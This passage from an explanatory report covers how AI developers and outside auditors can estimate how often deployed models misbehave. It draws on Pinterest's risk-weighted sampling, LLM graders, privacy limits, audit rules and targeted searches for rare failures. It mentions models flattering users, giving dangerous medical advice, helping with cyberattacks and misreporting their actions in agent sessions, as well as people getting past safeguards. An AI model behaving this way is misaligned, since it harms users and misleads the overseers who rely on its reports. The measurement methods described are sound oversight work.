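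In production, the risk scores made the share of rule-breaking items in the sample 6 to 11 times as high as drawing by views alone. In a simulation, they narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising the scores to the fourth power, which favours risky items far more strongly, increased the share of violations to a fifth of the sample. But it also made the interval 2.9 times as wide, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. Making the risk scores much less accurate widened the interval by 63% but left the estimates unbiased.

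Analysts can break down one daily sample in many ways. For each sampled item, Pinterest stores the number of its views from each country and each part of the site, so analysts can calculate a rate for search results or for one country without drawing a new sample. An AI company could do the same with products, languages and account types, though a small segment may contain too few cases for a useful estimate.

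At Pinterest, a language model labels the sampled items, which the company says costs about 95% less per label than human review. Before launching a measure, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three people. After launch, people check a random subsample drawn by the same method. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can typically detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to another.

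Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is another reason not to measure frequency by counting complaints. They also note that ambiguous rules and shifts in topic often cause more of the daily change in prevalence than sampling error does, and a larger sample would not fix either. Pinterest keeps its absolute rates confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

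Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that AI tools will help measure prevalence in the company's next reports. A new grader can shift a measured rate even if the content stays the same, so a company that switches graders should have the old and new ones label the same sample for a while and publish the difference in their results.

### Privacy and the cost of grading

Platforms mostly sample content that people posted for others to see, whereas a chat with an AI model is often private. Some users and business customers have terms that forbid anyone from reading their conversations. If the company can't read 10% of its traffic, it can estimate the rate for the other 90% but not for the whole. The overall rate could be anywhere from 18% to 28% for flattery, and from 0.09% to about 10% for the medicine example.

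The company could ask a random selection of the excluded users for permission, but some would refuse, and, as in polling, those who agree might differ from those who don't. If the terms allow automated processing, an AI grader could read the excluded conversations and report only a total. Experts couldn't check the grader's mistakes in those conversations, so the company would have to assume that the grader errs as often in them as in the ones experts can read.

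Grading is the other large expense. If an expert needs three minutes per conversation, 10,000 conversations take 500 hours. A large company can afford that once a quarter, but doing it every day is expensive, so Pinterest has a model do most of the labelling and uses people to check it. Long agent sessions would cost far more to grade, since a grader may have to read hundreds of actions to tell whether the model did what it reported.

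### What outside auditors need

A random sample can only represent the list it comes from, so an outside auditor needs access to the list as well as the sample. The list can contain only identification numbers, so giving it to the auditor reveals little about users. The auditor should choose the random numbers only after the company has finalized the list, so that neither side can influence which items are selected.

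An auditor could also test whether the list is complete by holding ordinary conversations from undisclosed accounts, then checking whether they are on the list. If the auditor holds 300 conversations and all of them are on the list, probably no more than 1% of similar conversations are missing. Conversations from personal accounts would not test whether business traffic is on the list, so the auditor would need accounts of each kind.

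Earlier outside reviews of prevalence measures had less access than this. According to Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019), an advisory group reviewed the company's processes and confidential documents but didn't have unrestricted access to its systems, partly to protect users' privacy. An audit can also be narrow. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes an outside opinion that the company's enforcement figures for late 2021 were fairly stated according to specified criteria. This is useful assurance that Meta followed its method, but not that the method was the best one for measuring harm.

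The EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) governs yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It entitles auditors to all the data they need, including personal data. Its preamble allows them to examine a sample, provided they aim for a representative one and justify its size and how they drew it. They should also try to minimise the risk that the sample leads to a different conclusion from the full data, for example by stating the margin of error and why it is acceptable. These audits cover platforms rather than AI models as such, though the preamble mentions chat features built on large language models.

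In 2026, Illinois passed the first US state law requiring independent audits of large frontier AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the yearly audits begin in 2028, follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and cover compliance with the law and the developer's internal controls. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers must give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license the auditing organisations.

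An auditor could confirm that a developer followed its safety framework without estimating how often its model misbehaves. But if the framework relies on a published rate, the auditor would have good reason to ask for the list of conversations from which the sample was drawn and each conversation's chance of being selected.

### Failures that need a targeted search

Some failures are too rare to find with a random sample of practical size. Suppose the model gives useful help with a serious cyberattack in one conversation in ten million, or 100 times a month on the invented service. A random sample of 10,000 conversations has about a 0.1% chance of including a case. If a classifier flagged 100,000 conversations that included all 100 cases, grading a random 5,000 of them would find five cases on average. But if the company also graded 5,000 random unflagged conversations and found no cases,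 it could rule out only rates above 0.06% among the unflagged traffic, which is 6,000 times the true overall rate. The company would have found the problem but could not rule out that it was much larger.

Attackers' behaviour can also change overnight. If someone discovers tomorrow how to get past the model's safeguards, thousands of people may be using the method within a week, but an audit of last month's traffic will contain no trace of it. To find such weaknesses in advance, testers must write prompts that no user has sent yet. The EU regulation's preamble includes adversarial testing among the methods auditors can use.

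Random sampling and targeted searches can still support each other. Examples from testers can improve the classifier, so that it flags more of the real cases. The estimate can also include known problem cases without being biased by them. Suppose users complain about 5,000 conversations before the draw. The company grades all of them and samples the rest as before. Each of the 5,000 had an inclusion probability of 1, so each counts once. If grading confirms 2,000 cases of the dangerous medical advice, those cases contribute 0.0002 percentage points to a rate of about 0.1%.

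A targeted search needs a separate test of how much it misses, and a random check is often too weak for this. Anthropic's scan for signs of internet access did not flag about 472 million transcripts. If reviewers had read 3,000 of those at random and found no incidents, the 95% upper limit under the rule of three would still have been about 472,000 missed incidents. Staff can learn more by planting known incidents and counting how many the search finds. A search that found all 60 planted incidents would probably catch at least 95% of similar ones, though a real incident could differ from any that staff thought to plant.
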